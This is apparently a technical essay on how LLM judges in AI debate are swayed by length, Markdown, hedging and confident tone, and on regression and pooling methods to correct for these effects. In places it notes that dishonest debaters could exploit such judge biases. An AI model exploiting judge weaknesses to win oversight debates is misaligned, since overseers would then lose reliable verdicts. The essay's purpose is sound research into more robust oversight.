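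| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted | True share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 52% | 60% |
| Long solutions | 0.95 | 0.50 | 77% | 60% |

The short and long solutions are equally good, although the raw verdicts make the long ones look much better. The error rates also help interpret single verdicts. Of the solutions the judge accepts, 92% of the short ones and 74% of the long ones are correct.

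Unlike the regression, this method allows length to affect the judge differently for correct and incorrect answers. In the example, length raises the chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct solutions and by 40 for incorrect ones. A single style coefficient would average the two effects.

But the method needs many labels. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide requires about 640 labels when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and the true share is 50%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Estimating the share separately for short and long texts with the same precision doubles that number. The error rates must also carry over to the new texts. If debaters learn to write long arguments that are wrong in new ways, the old specificity for long texts no longer applies.

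### Real differences that disappear with the bias

A researcher can tell the judge to ignore a feature instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* shows that this can cause resolution loss, in which the judge calls two answers equal although one is better. The paper studies citation-like presentation, such as source titles and evidence blocks, but several of the prompts also tell the judge to disregard length and polish.

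The main test uses 100 pairs of answers to questions that require combining several facts. Both answers in a pair reach the same correct conclusion, but the plain one gives all the supporting steps, while the one with citations omits or weakens a necessary step. Two annotators, who did not know which answer the designers considered better, both preferred the plain one in 91 pairs. The judges compared each pair in both orders under five prompts of increasing strictness. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favoured the better answer. Almost all the others were ties.

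| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Do not prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish in themselves | 99 | 91 | 82.5 |
| Put correctness first, and use complete support only to break ties | 99 | 71.5 | 79 |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2 | 11 | 15 |

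The last row is unsurprising, because that prompt tells the judge to disregard missing support. The fourth row is better evidence of resolution loss. That prompt explicitly allows the judge to use complete support to decide between two correct answers, but Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21%.

The strict prompt worked as intended on pairs with the same substance. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time under the plain prompt but judged every pair a tie under the strict one. Ties can also be reasonable when the difference is slight. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only a little more specific, and both annotators preferred it in just one pair.

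The mildest warning seems to have been the best of the five prompts. On the pairs with a slight difference, it reduced GPT-5.5's preference for the worse answer from 50.5% to zero, and did the same for the other two judges. On the pairs with a missing step, it made the judges at most 3 points worse. In debates where the judge has to pick a winner, a loss of resolution would probably produce verdicts close to 50% instead of ties.

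The paper also tests a two-step method in which the judge first reduces each answer to a record of its conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps, then compares the records without seeing the originals. The three judges picked the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, but the method costs more than five times as much as a single verdict. Because the first step already lists what is missing, much of the judging may happen there.

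### Length and truth in debates

Whether a length correction would help in debate depends on how often the longer or more elaborate side is right. A brief search found no debate data that report speech length separately for the correct and incorrect sides. Either side could be the longer one, since an honest debater may have more evidence to present, while a dishonest one may need more words to explain the evidence away. A single benchmark can contain both cases, as LLMBar does in its Neighbor and Natural subsets.

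The effect of extra words also depends on what they add. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with the same content but penalised obvious filler. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, judges preferred the original answer to a version with empty text added in 92% to 99.8% of comparisons. A word-count coefficient averages the penalty for padding with the reward for elaboration. For arguments, the number of clauses that add no claim or evidence would be a more useful feature, although someone would have to identify them.

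The nearest evidence concerns what debaters believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models several times for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model gave consistent answers to reworded versions. The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Separately, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position the model held and one against it.

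Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. But GPT-5-chat rated the arguments they made against it as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. If the same happened with factual questions, the debater defending the false answer might write the clearer speech, and a correction for clarity would favour the correct answer.

That goes well beyond these results. The questions have no correct answers, and a model can sincerely believe something false. The two findings also come from different judges, so they may reflect a disagreement between Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5-chat. Carro and colleagues asked all debaters for about 200 words per turn, which leaves little room for differences in length.

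Anyone with debate transcripts and an answer key can fill this gap by counting how often the correct side wrote more words. About 120 debates are enough to estimate that share to within 9 percentage points, which would distinguish an even split from the 59% at which the correction stopped helping in the example above. Experimenters can also set each side's style, as in the detective-story debates discussed below, but the results then cannot show how length and truth are related when debaters write freely.

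### A validation procedure for argument judgments

The following procedure is the author's synthesis of these checks. It is not a published protocol, and it is untested as a whole.

1. Collect debates on questions with known answers, similar to those on which the judge will be used. Let each debater argue both sides, and run the judge in both orders.
2. Set aside half of the questions, with all their debates, for testing. Count how often the correct side wrote the longer speech in the other half.
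3. Compute the judge's accuracy separately for debates in which the longer speech is right, those in which it is wrong, and those in which the lengths are within about 10% of each other. If accuracy is also poor in the last group, length is not the main problem.
4. Estimate the correction on the first half, with a term for the correct side, or from speeches rewritten in two styles. Then fix the coefficients.
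5. Apply the correction to the test half, and report accuracy for the same three groups as well as overall. Only debates in which the correction changes the winner can show whether it helps. If it changes 40 winners, at least 27 of the changes should be improvements before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
6. Add pairs of arguments that differ only in style, and pairs in which one argument lacks a necessary step. The correction should bring the first kind close to 50% and leave the better argument ahead in the second.
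7. Use the correction only if it passes both tests. Otherwise, report the raw verdicts together with the judge's error rates for short and long speeches.
8. Repeat the test with new labels when the judge, the debaters or the type of question changes, and at intervals during training if the debaters learn from the corrected verdicts.

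## How style effects differ between judges, tasks and topics

A correction that suits one judge can be useless or harmful for another. Xu and colleagues used their lists of statements about the Moon to compare fifteen judges. Each pool had 30 lists, of which about half were elaborate and five were fully correct. Recall is the share of those five that rank in the top five.

The prior sets the size of each style coefficient, as the identification proof implies, so a single value means little on its own. The coefficients can be compared only with one another, because they all use the same kind of pool, the same prior and the same feature. The order preference is positive if the judge favours the text it reads first.

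| Judge | Pools | Style coefficient | Order preference | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
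| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
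| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The last judge did worse than picking at random, which would find 17% of the best lists. Among the other fourteen, the correction helped five cheap judges by 0.20 to 0.32, helped Phi-4 slightly, and made Claude Haiku 4.5 a little worse. It changed nothing for the remaining seven, which already had perfect recall.

The samples are small, and only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant. Xu and colleagues used an exact permutation test, which calculates how often randomly assigning signs to each pool's gain would give an average as large as the observed one. Three pools allow only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.25 even if every pool improves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged just one pool each.

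The coefficients of the judges with perfect recall range from +0.05 to +0.63. Even a bonus of 0.63 does no harm if the judge puts, say, 2.0 log-odds between a fully correct list and one with an error. Whether the bonus affects the ranking depends on its size relative to the gaps in quality that the judge perceives.

Some of these smaller coefficients may not reflect a preference at all. Xu and colleagues allowed a chance correlation of up to 0.12 between elaboration and quality. If the correlation in a pool is 0.1 and a judge's apparent qualities have a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.1 × 3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, even if the judge ignores elaboration. (The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a feature that is 1 for half the texts and 0 for the rest.)

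### Formatting and length in five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges, using experiments run between April and June 2025. He built pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict is a tie. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with a given feature, minus the share in which it prefers the other version. A score of +1 means the judge always prefers the version with the feature, and 0 means it has no overall preference. If the judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.40 means it prefers the version with the feature in 70% of pairs.

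| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

All five judges preferred Markdown, though GPT-4o only slightly. To check whether Markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o picked it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. There were only two annotators, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

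The evidence that some judges prefer shorter answers is weaker. With 50 pairs, a score's margin of error can reach 0.28, so the negative values for Claude and GPT-4o may be due to chance. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is harder to explain by chance. All five judges could also recognise useful length, picking a complete answer over a truncated version of it in at least 88% of cases.

The last column comes from a prompt that asks the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict. This prompt reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 but raised GPT-4o's preference for length from about zero to +0.26. A style coefficient therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and an analyst who rewrites the prompt should estimate the coefficient again.

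The best remedy also varied with the judge and the task. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, a prompt with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, run in both answer orders, raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%. GPT-4o's agreement barely changed (65.0% and 65.7%). On LLMBar, running the plain prompt in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer, so a tie is always wrong.

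### Judges with similar totals and different weaknesses

A judge may resist one style feature and be sensitive to another. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, including length, formatting, citations, emotional tone, majority opinion and answer order. They started from pairs in which people had marked the better answer. For the stylistic biases, a language model added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the edit seemed to have changed which answer was better.

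Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. If a judge is right about 80 of 100 original pairs and wrong about 20 of those 80 once the worse answer is made longer, its rate for length is 25%. The rate excludes pairs the judge already got wrong, so it doesn't simply measure weak reasoning. The table gives percentages for five of the eighteen judges, and its overall column covers all twelve biases.

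| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Length | Formatting | Order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 | 38.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini have almost the same accuracy and similar overall rates, but Claude is about twice as sensitive to formatting as to length, while the reverse is true of o4-mini. An analyst therefore could not correct both judges by scaling one set of coefficients by a general level of bias.

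Accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models each judged about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but their overall rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

The bias sensitivity rate can't be converted into a style coefficient. It depends on how close the original pairs were, because a small style bonus reverses only close verdicts. It also includes verdicts that changed because the judge was inconsistent. The edits were designed to favour the worse answer, yet while 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong, 291 changed from wrong to right. Some of the 384 would therefore probably have changed without any bias.

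### Differences between topics

Soumik also broke down the preference for Markdown by type of question. Each figure below is based on ten questions, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Judge | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
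| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Ten questions are too few to trust a single figure, but all five judges had their lowest score on creative writing, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o's overall score of +0.10 averages a preference for Markdown on factual questions and one for prose on creative writing. Subtracting that average from every verdict would under-correct on factual questions and correct in the wrong direction on creative writing.

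Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to use. If so, part of the difference between topics reflects quality, and a larger score does not always mean a larger bias. Creative writing also differs from a debate about values, so these results do not show whether factual and value questions need separate corrections in debate.

Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with statements about Python and algorithms. The correction again helped Llama-3.1-8B, raising recall from 0.46 to 0.72. They report a style coefficient of +1.74 for these lists and compare it with +0.99 for the Moon, but their main table gives +1.78 for the Moon, so it is unclear whether the topic changed the coefficient.

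### Longer dialogues and longer turns

The sign of a length effect can depend on the unit of length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) generated four interviews from each of 100 job histories. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, read the interviews in pairs and chose the one less likely to be written by an AI, with instructions to ignore length.

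De Baer and colleagues subtracted each interview's losses from its wins and used a regression to test whether length predicted the difference. Longer interviews did slightly worse, but interviews with more characters per utterance did better, and this second effect was stronger. Both results held for both judges.

De Baer and colleagues conclude that telling a judge to ignore length is effective, but they did not run the same comparison without the instruction, so they cannot tell how much difference it made. The length effects may also come from how the interviews were generated. The judges strongly preferred interviews between two agents to those written by one model, and the methods produced interviews of different lengths. A regression on length without a term for the method attributes some of the method's effect to length.

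If the number of turns in a debate varies, it matters whether length is measured in total words or words per turn. Suppose Alice writes 1,200 words in 12 turns and Bob writes 1,000 words in five. Alice writes more in total, but Bob's turns are twice as long on average. A judge biased towards long turns would favour Bob, and a regression on total words could then wrongly suggest a bias towards brevity. If both debaters have the same fixed number of turns, the two measures are proportional and either can be used.

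### When long arguments are harder to judge

Length can also make a judge less accurate without making it favour long arguments. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 rank the arguments in 19 debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against proposals. The models saw only the text of each debate. The reference ranking came from a map of which arguments attack or support which others. Every argument starts with the same weight, support raises its score, and attacks lower it, with stronger attackers lowering it more.

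Sanayei and colleagues divided the arguments into quarters by length and computed the rank correlation with the reference in each quarter:

| Prompt | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with three worked examples | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

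With plain instructions, agreement with the reference ranking was highest for the shortest quarter of arguments, but it did not fall steadily as length increased. Each quarter contains only about 60 arguments. The reference ranking is also a debatable standard, because it does not account for how good an argument is apart from its supporters and attackers.

A length coefficient cannot correct for a judge that loses track of long arguments. Suppose that, with such a judge, an honest debater leads by 1.0 log-odds when both sides write short speeches but by only 0.3 when both write long ones. Her chance of winning falls from 73% to 57%, but the correction is zero in both debates because the two sides' speeches are equally long.

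The regression for debaters can represent this with an extra term, η × t × (combined length), where t again marks which speaker has the correct answer. A negative η means that having the correct answer helps a speaker less in long debates. The analyst can then trust those verdicts less but can't recover the distinctions that the judge missed. Changing how the judge works may help more. When Sanayei and colleagues gave their judges three worked examples, the judges were about equally accurate at every length.

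### One coefficient for two judges

An analyst who has verdicts from several judges may be tempted to estimate one style coefficient for all of them, as Arena does for all its voters. Suppose judge A adds 2.0 log-odds for the longer speech and judge B adds nothing. The analyst subtracts the average, 1.0, from both. The honest debater leads by 0.5 on substance according to both judges. The table gives her log-odds and her chance of winning:

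| | Before correction | After subtracting 1.0 | With each judge's own coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, rival writes more | −1.5 (18%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Judge B, rival writes more | 0.5 (62%) | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Judge A, honest debater writes more | 2.5 (92%) | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Judge B, honest debater writes more | 0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.5 (62%) |

The correction removes only half of judge A's bias and gives judge B a new bias against length. In the last row, it switches the verdict from the honest debater to her opponent.

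The errors cancel if both judges read every debate and the analyst averages their log-odds. When the rival writes more, for example, the average of −0.5 and 1.5 is 0.5, which is correct. The errors don't cancel if judge A reads some debates and judge B reads others, as when an organiser uses a cheap judge for most debates and an expensive one for the hardest. Xu and colleagues mention that combining two judges in a model with a single bias term backfires, but give no figures.

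With equal numbers of verdicts from each judge, a pooled regression would give a length coefficient below the average of the two judges' coefficients. If the debaters are evenly matched, judge A picks the longer speech 88% of the time and judge B 50%, which correspond to coefficients of 2 and 0. The longer speech then wins 69% of the time overall, which gives a pooled coefficient of 0.8, compared with an average of 1. The estimate is lower still if most of the verdicts come from judge B.

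### Separate fits and interaction terms

The simplest way to handle differences between judges is to fit a separate regression for each one. This doesn't assume that judges are alike, but it needs enough verdicts from each judge to estimate that judge's whole regression. With ten debaters and four style features, the regression for debaters has 15 numbers to estimate, so five judges require 75 estimates.

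Fits based on few verdicts can be misleading. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04, and they conclude that individual preferences differ greatly from the aggregate. However, Elo ratings computed from the same votes had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking, so the measured disagreement depends on the rating method as well as on users' tastes. A user who casts 25 votes on up to 20 models provides little more than one vote for each model strength being estimated, so much of the disagreement is probably noise.

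An interaction term lets the style coefficient vary while the judges share other parts of the regression. For two judges, the style term becomes:

(c + h × J) × style difference

J is 0 for judge A and 1 for judge B, so judge A's coefficient is c and judge B's is c + h. In the example above, c is 2 and h is −2. The same method works for topics, with J equal to 1 for value questions and 0 for factual ones.

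If five judges share the nine differences in debater strength but each has its own style coefficients, order preference and truth term, the regression estimates 9 + 5 × 6 = 39 numbers instead of 75. This reduction depends on the judges agreeing about how far apart the debaters are. If one judge is much more sensitive to quality than another, the analyst must also estimate a sensitivity for each judge.

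Estimating a difference between two coefficients takes more data than estimating one coefficient. For a standardised feature in fairly even contests, with the verdicts divided equally between two judges, the margin of error for the difference h is roughly 7.8 divided by the square root of the total number of verdicts. This is twice the margin for a single coefficient estimated from all the verdicts. Distinguishing a difference of 0.25 from zero therefore takes about 1,000 verdicts, whereas a single coefficient of 0.25 takes about 250.

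The number of interactions also grows quickly. With five judges, three types of question and four features, there are 60 style coefficients. Some will look unusual by chance, so an analyst should decide in advance which differences to test.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one shared coefficient and fully separate ones. It draws each judge's estimate toward the average of all judges, and it draws a noisy estimate further than a precise one:

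adjusted coefficient = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × common mean

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true coefficients across judges, and s is the standard error of this judge's own estimate. If judges differ greatly or this judge has given many verdicts, w is close to 1 and the adjusted estimate stays close to the judge's own. If judges are nearly alike, w is close to 0 and every judge's adjusted estimate is close to the common mean.

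The style coefficients of the fourteen competent judges in Xu and colleagues' table have a mean and standard deviation of 0.62 each. As an illustration, suppose the common mean and τ are both 0.6, and an analyst tests a new judge on arguments rewritten in two styles and estimates its coefficient at 1.8. At that coefficient, about 23 independent verdicts give a standard error of 0.6, so w is 0.5 and the adjusted coefficient is 1.2. About 205 verdicts give a standard error of 0.2, so w is 0.9 and the adjusted coefficient is 1.68.

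Partial pooling reduces the average error across many judges, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose the common mean is 1.0 and a judge prefers terse speeches, with a true coefficient of −0.5. If its few verdicts give the right estimate and w is 0.5, partial pooling changes the coefficient to 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 leaves a bias of −0.75, compared with −0.5 without any correction.

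Partial pooling also needs enough judges to estimate how much they differ. Two or three judges provide very little information about τ, so the analyst's prior for τ largely determines the result. With ten or more judges, the estimate is more reliable if they resemble the judge to be corrected. Coefficients from small judges such as Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor guide to those of a new frontier model. An analyst can let the common mean depend on the judge's size or accuracy, but this adds another relationship to estimate from the same few judges.

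All three remedies estimate how judges differ, so they can't remove an error that the judges share. For example, if longer speeches contain better evidence, every coefficient and the common mean will be too high. Correcting them still requires rewritten speeches or trusted labels.

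## Confidence and hedging as measured features

A program can count words and headers exactly, but it has to infer a debater's confidence from the wording, usually from epistemic markers: hedges such as "probably" and boosters such as "certainly". To adjust for these markers, an analyst has to turn them into a number for each speech. Arena's control for tone does not provide that number, because an answer can be both cheerful and unsure.

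### Four ways to score an argument

Suppose Alice makes this argument, which is 40 words long:

> The bridge is probably safe. Engineers inspected it in May and definitely found no cracks. The rust on the railing may look bad, but it is not clearly a structural problem. I would bet on another twenty years of service.

The simplest method is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists 12 hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and any word starting with "seem", and seven boosters, including "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores any of these if a negation such as "not" is among the three words before it. Alice therefore uses two hedges ("probably" and "may") and one booster ("definitely"). The negation rule correctly keeps "not clearly" from counting as a booster, but doesn't count it as a hedge. The list also misses "I would bet on", and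 a program that ignores capitalization would count the month of May as a third hedge.

Dividing by length gives 5 hedges and 2.5 boosters per hundred words. These rates make long and short speeches comparable, but they depend on padding. If Alice added 40 words without any markers, her hedging rate would halve, even though she would be no more certain.

A language model can instead rate the whole speech. With the prompt from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model scores assertiveness from 0 to 1. This rating can reflect phrases such as "I would bet on", but it depends on the instructions. Under this prompt, an answer that avoids the question gets the maximum score, so an evasive debater would look completely confident.

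*Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging on a scale from 1 to 5 that also counts caveats and opposing arguments. Alice would probably get a 3 because she mentions the rust. If she cut that sentence, she would hedge less on this scale but leave an obvious objection unanswered. Adjusting for this score would therefore remove some substance along with style.

The most detailed method records the certainty of each claim. A model can help to find the markers, as in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which has Gemini 3 Flash extract every word or phrase that signals a degree of belief. The analyst then links each marker to a claim and gives it a value. The percentages here are illustrative, since readers disagree about what "probably" means:

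| Claim | Wording | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe | "probably" | 70% |
| Engineers found no cracks | "definitely" | 99% |
| The rust is not a structural problem | "not clearly" | 60% |
| The bridge will last another twenty years | "I would bet on" | 75% |

The average is 76%, but the individual values are more useful. Alice is sure of the inspection and less sure of her conclusion. If she swapped "probably" and "definitely", she would be sure of her conclusion and less sure of the evidence for it, but the word counts would stay the same.

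### How judges react to markers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that model judges penalise hedging. The evidence comes from its benchmark, EMBER, for which GPT-4o added common hedges and boosters to existing answers. People checked that the edited answers read naturally and that their correctness had not changed.

One part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge sees a reference answer and decides whether each answer is correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 90.1% with boosters and 47.8% with hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% in plain form, 91.2% with boosters and 73.7% with hedges. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more correct answers when they contained hedges.

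Rejecting hedged answers also raised the judges' accuracy on wrong answers. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2% when those answers contained hedges. If most answers in the test had been wrong, this bias would have made the judges seem more skilled than they were.

The other part is closer to debate. It has 823 instances, in each of which the judge reads a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct one, in per cent:

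| Judge | No markers | Correct one hedged | Incorrect one hedged | Correct one boosted | Correct one hedged, incorrect one boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 90.3 |

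All five judges penalised hedges most, but they also penalised boosters. A single score from unsure to certain would fit these verdicts badly because the judges preferred arguments in the middle of the scale, so the regression needs separate terms for hedges and boosters.

Converting the percentages to log-odds gives rough coefficients. A hedge lowers the log-odds that GPT-4o picks a response by about 0.6, and a booster lowers them by about 0.3. For Llama-3-8B, the reductions are about 1.4 and 0.5. GPT-4o's accuracy falls by only 5 points when the correct response contains a hedge, but these pairs are easy for it. In an evenly balanced debate, a 0.6 reduction would lower the hedging side's chance of winning from 50% to 35%.

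The penalty can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither used markers of confidence or hedging. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%.

Nine human annotators hardly reacted to the markers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% with boosters and 87.0% with hedges. But they judged only 100 questions, and they had the reference answers, so they had no reason to treat an answerer's doubt as evidence. People judging a debate without reference answers might react differently.

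### Newer evidence

Later studies also find that confident wording wins votes. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, and every model preferred the confident ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve biases, including assertiveness, by editing both answers in each pair to favour the worse one. Across 351 pairs, the edits reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's originally correct verdicts (only about 18), 10.3% of o4-mini's, 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 68.4% of Prometheus-7B's. Prometheus-7B is a small model trained specifically as a judge. Two annotators checked 16 of the pairs and found the better answer was still better after editing in 15.

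In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare pairs of summaries with the same content after making the tone of one summary more assertive. With a simple prompt, the assertive tone increased that summary's share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. With a prompt to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the increase was 8 to 14 points. It was at most 2 points when the judges had to quote evidence before scoring, but this method also produced ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons between equivalent summaries, which left few verdicts that tone could change. They report no confidence intervals.

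Here, assertiveness won votes, whereas EMBER's boosters lost them. The wording may explain the difference. One EMBER example is the awkward "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", while Tapwal and colleagues rewrote the tone of the whole summary. A coefficient estimated from inserted phrases may therefore have the wrong sign for a debater who sounds confident throughout.

Another test uses stronger judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. For 500 questions, they had a language model rewrite the wrong answer as a statement of absolute certainty and the correct one in uncertain language. The judges then picked the correct answer under three procedures. One was a standard prompt, and another added a warning about confident tone. In the third, which the paper calls self-debiasing,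 the judge wrote an analysis of whether tone had influenced its verdict and then decided again. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Confident tone seems to be a minor problem for these judges on these questions. Invented citations misled them much more often, lowering accuracy to 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0% with the standard prompt. But the citation test may also partly measure hedging, because the correct answer in one of its printed examples ends "not totally sure though".

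Yin and colleagues did not test the judges on the original answers, so the 7.6% of pairs that gpt-oss-120b got wrong includes questions it would have got wrong anyway. The warning corrected about half of these errors, which suggests that tone caused some of them. The test may also understate the effect of hedging, because the correct answer in the printed example is a plain, unhedged statement, the kind EMBER's judges preferred. The questions are also well known, so a strong judge can often rely on its own knowledge. In debate, the judge often can't tell which answer is right without the arguments, so tone may have more influence.

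### Errors in the score reduce the correction

All four scores contain errors, and these make the style coefficient too small. Suppose that 60% of the variation in a confidence score comes from real differences in confidence and 40% is random error. The score then captures 60% of the true variation. In the simplest case:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × variance of true confidence ÷ (variance of true confidence + variance of error)

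If the true coefficient is 1.0, the estimate is 1.0 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. Suppose Bob really is one unit more confident than Alice, and the judge adds 1.0 to his log-odds of winning for it. His score is also one unit higher on average, so the adjustment subtracts 0.6 and leaves a bias of 0.4. If the two are otherwise evenly matched, Bob wins 73% of the time before the adjustment and about 60% after it.

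The shrinkage to 60% is exact only in a linear model with one feature and random error. The Bradley-Terry regression is logistic, so the figure is approximate for debates. With several features, an error in one can also distort the coefficients of the others. Suppose that the judge rewards confidence by 1.0 per standard deviation and ignores length, and that longer speeches tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. With the same 60% score, a linear regression would give 0.53 for confidence and −0.24 for length, so the judge would seem to penalize long speeches.

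Systematic errors can be more harmful than random ones. If Bob always writes "I would bet on" instead of "probably", the word list overstates his confidence in every debate, and collecting more debates does not correct this.

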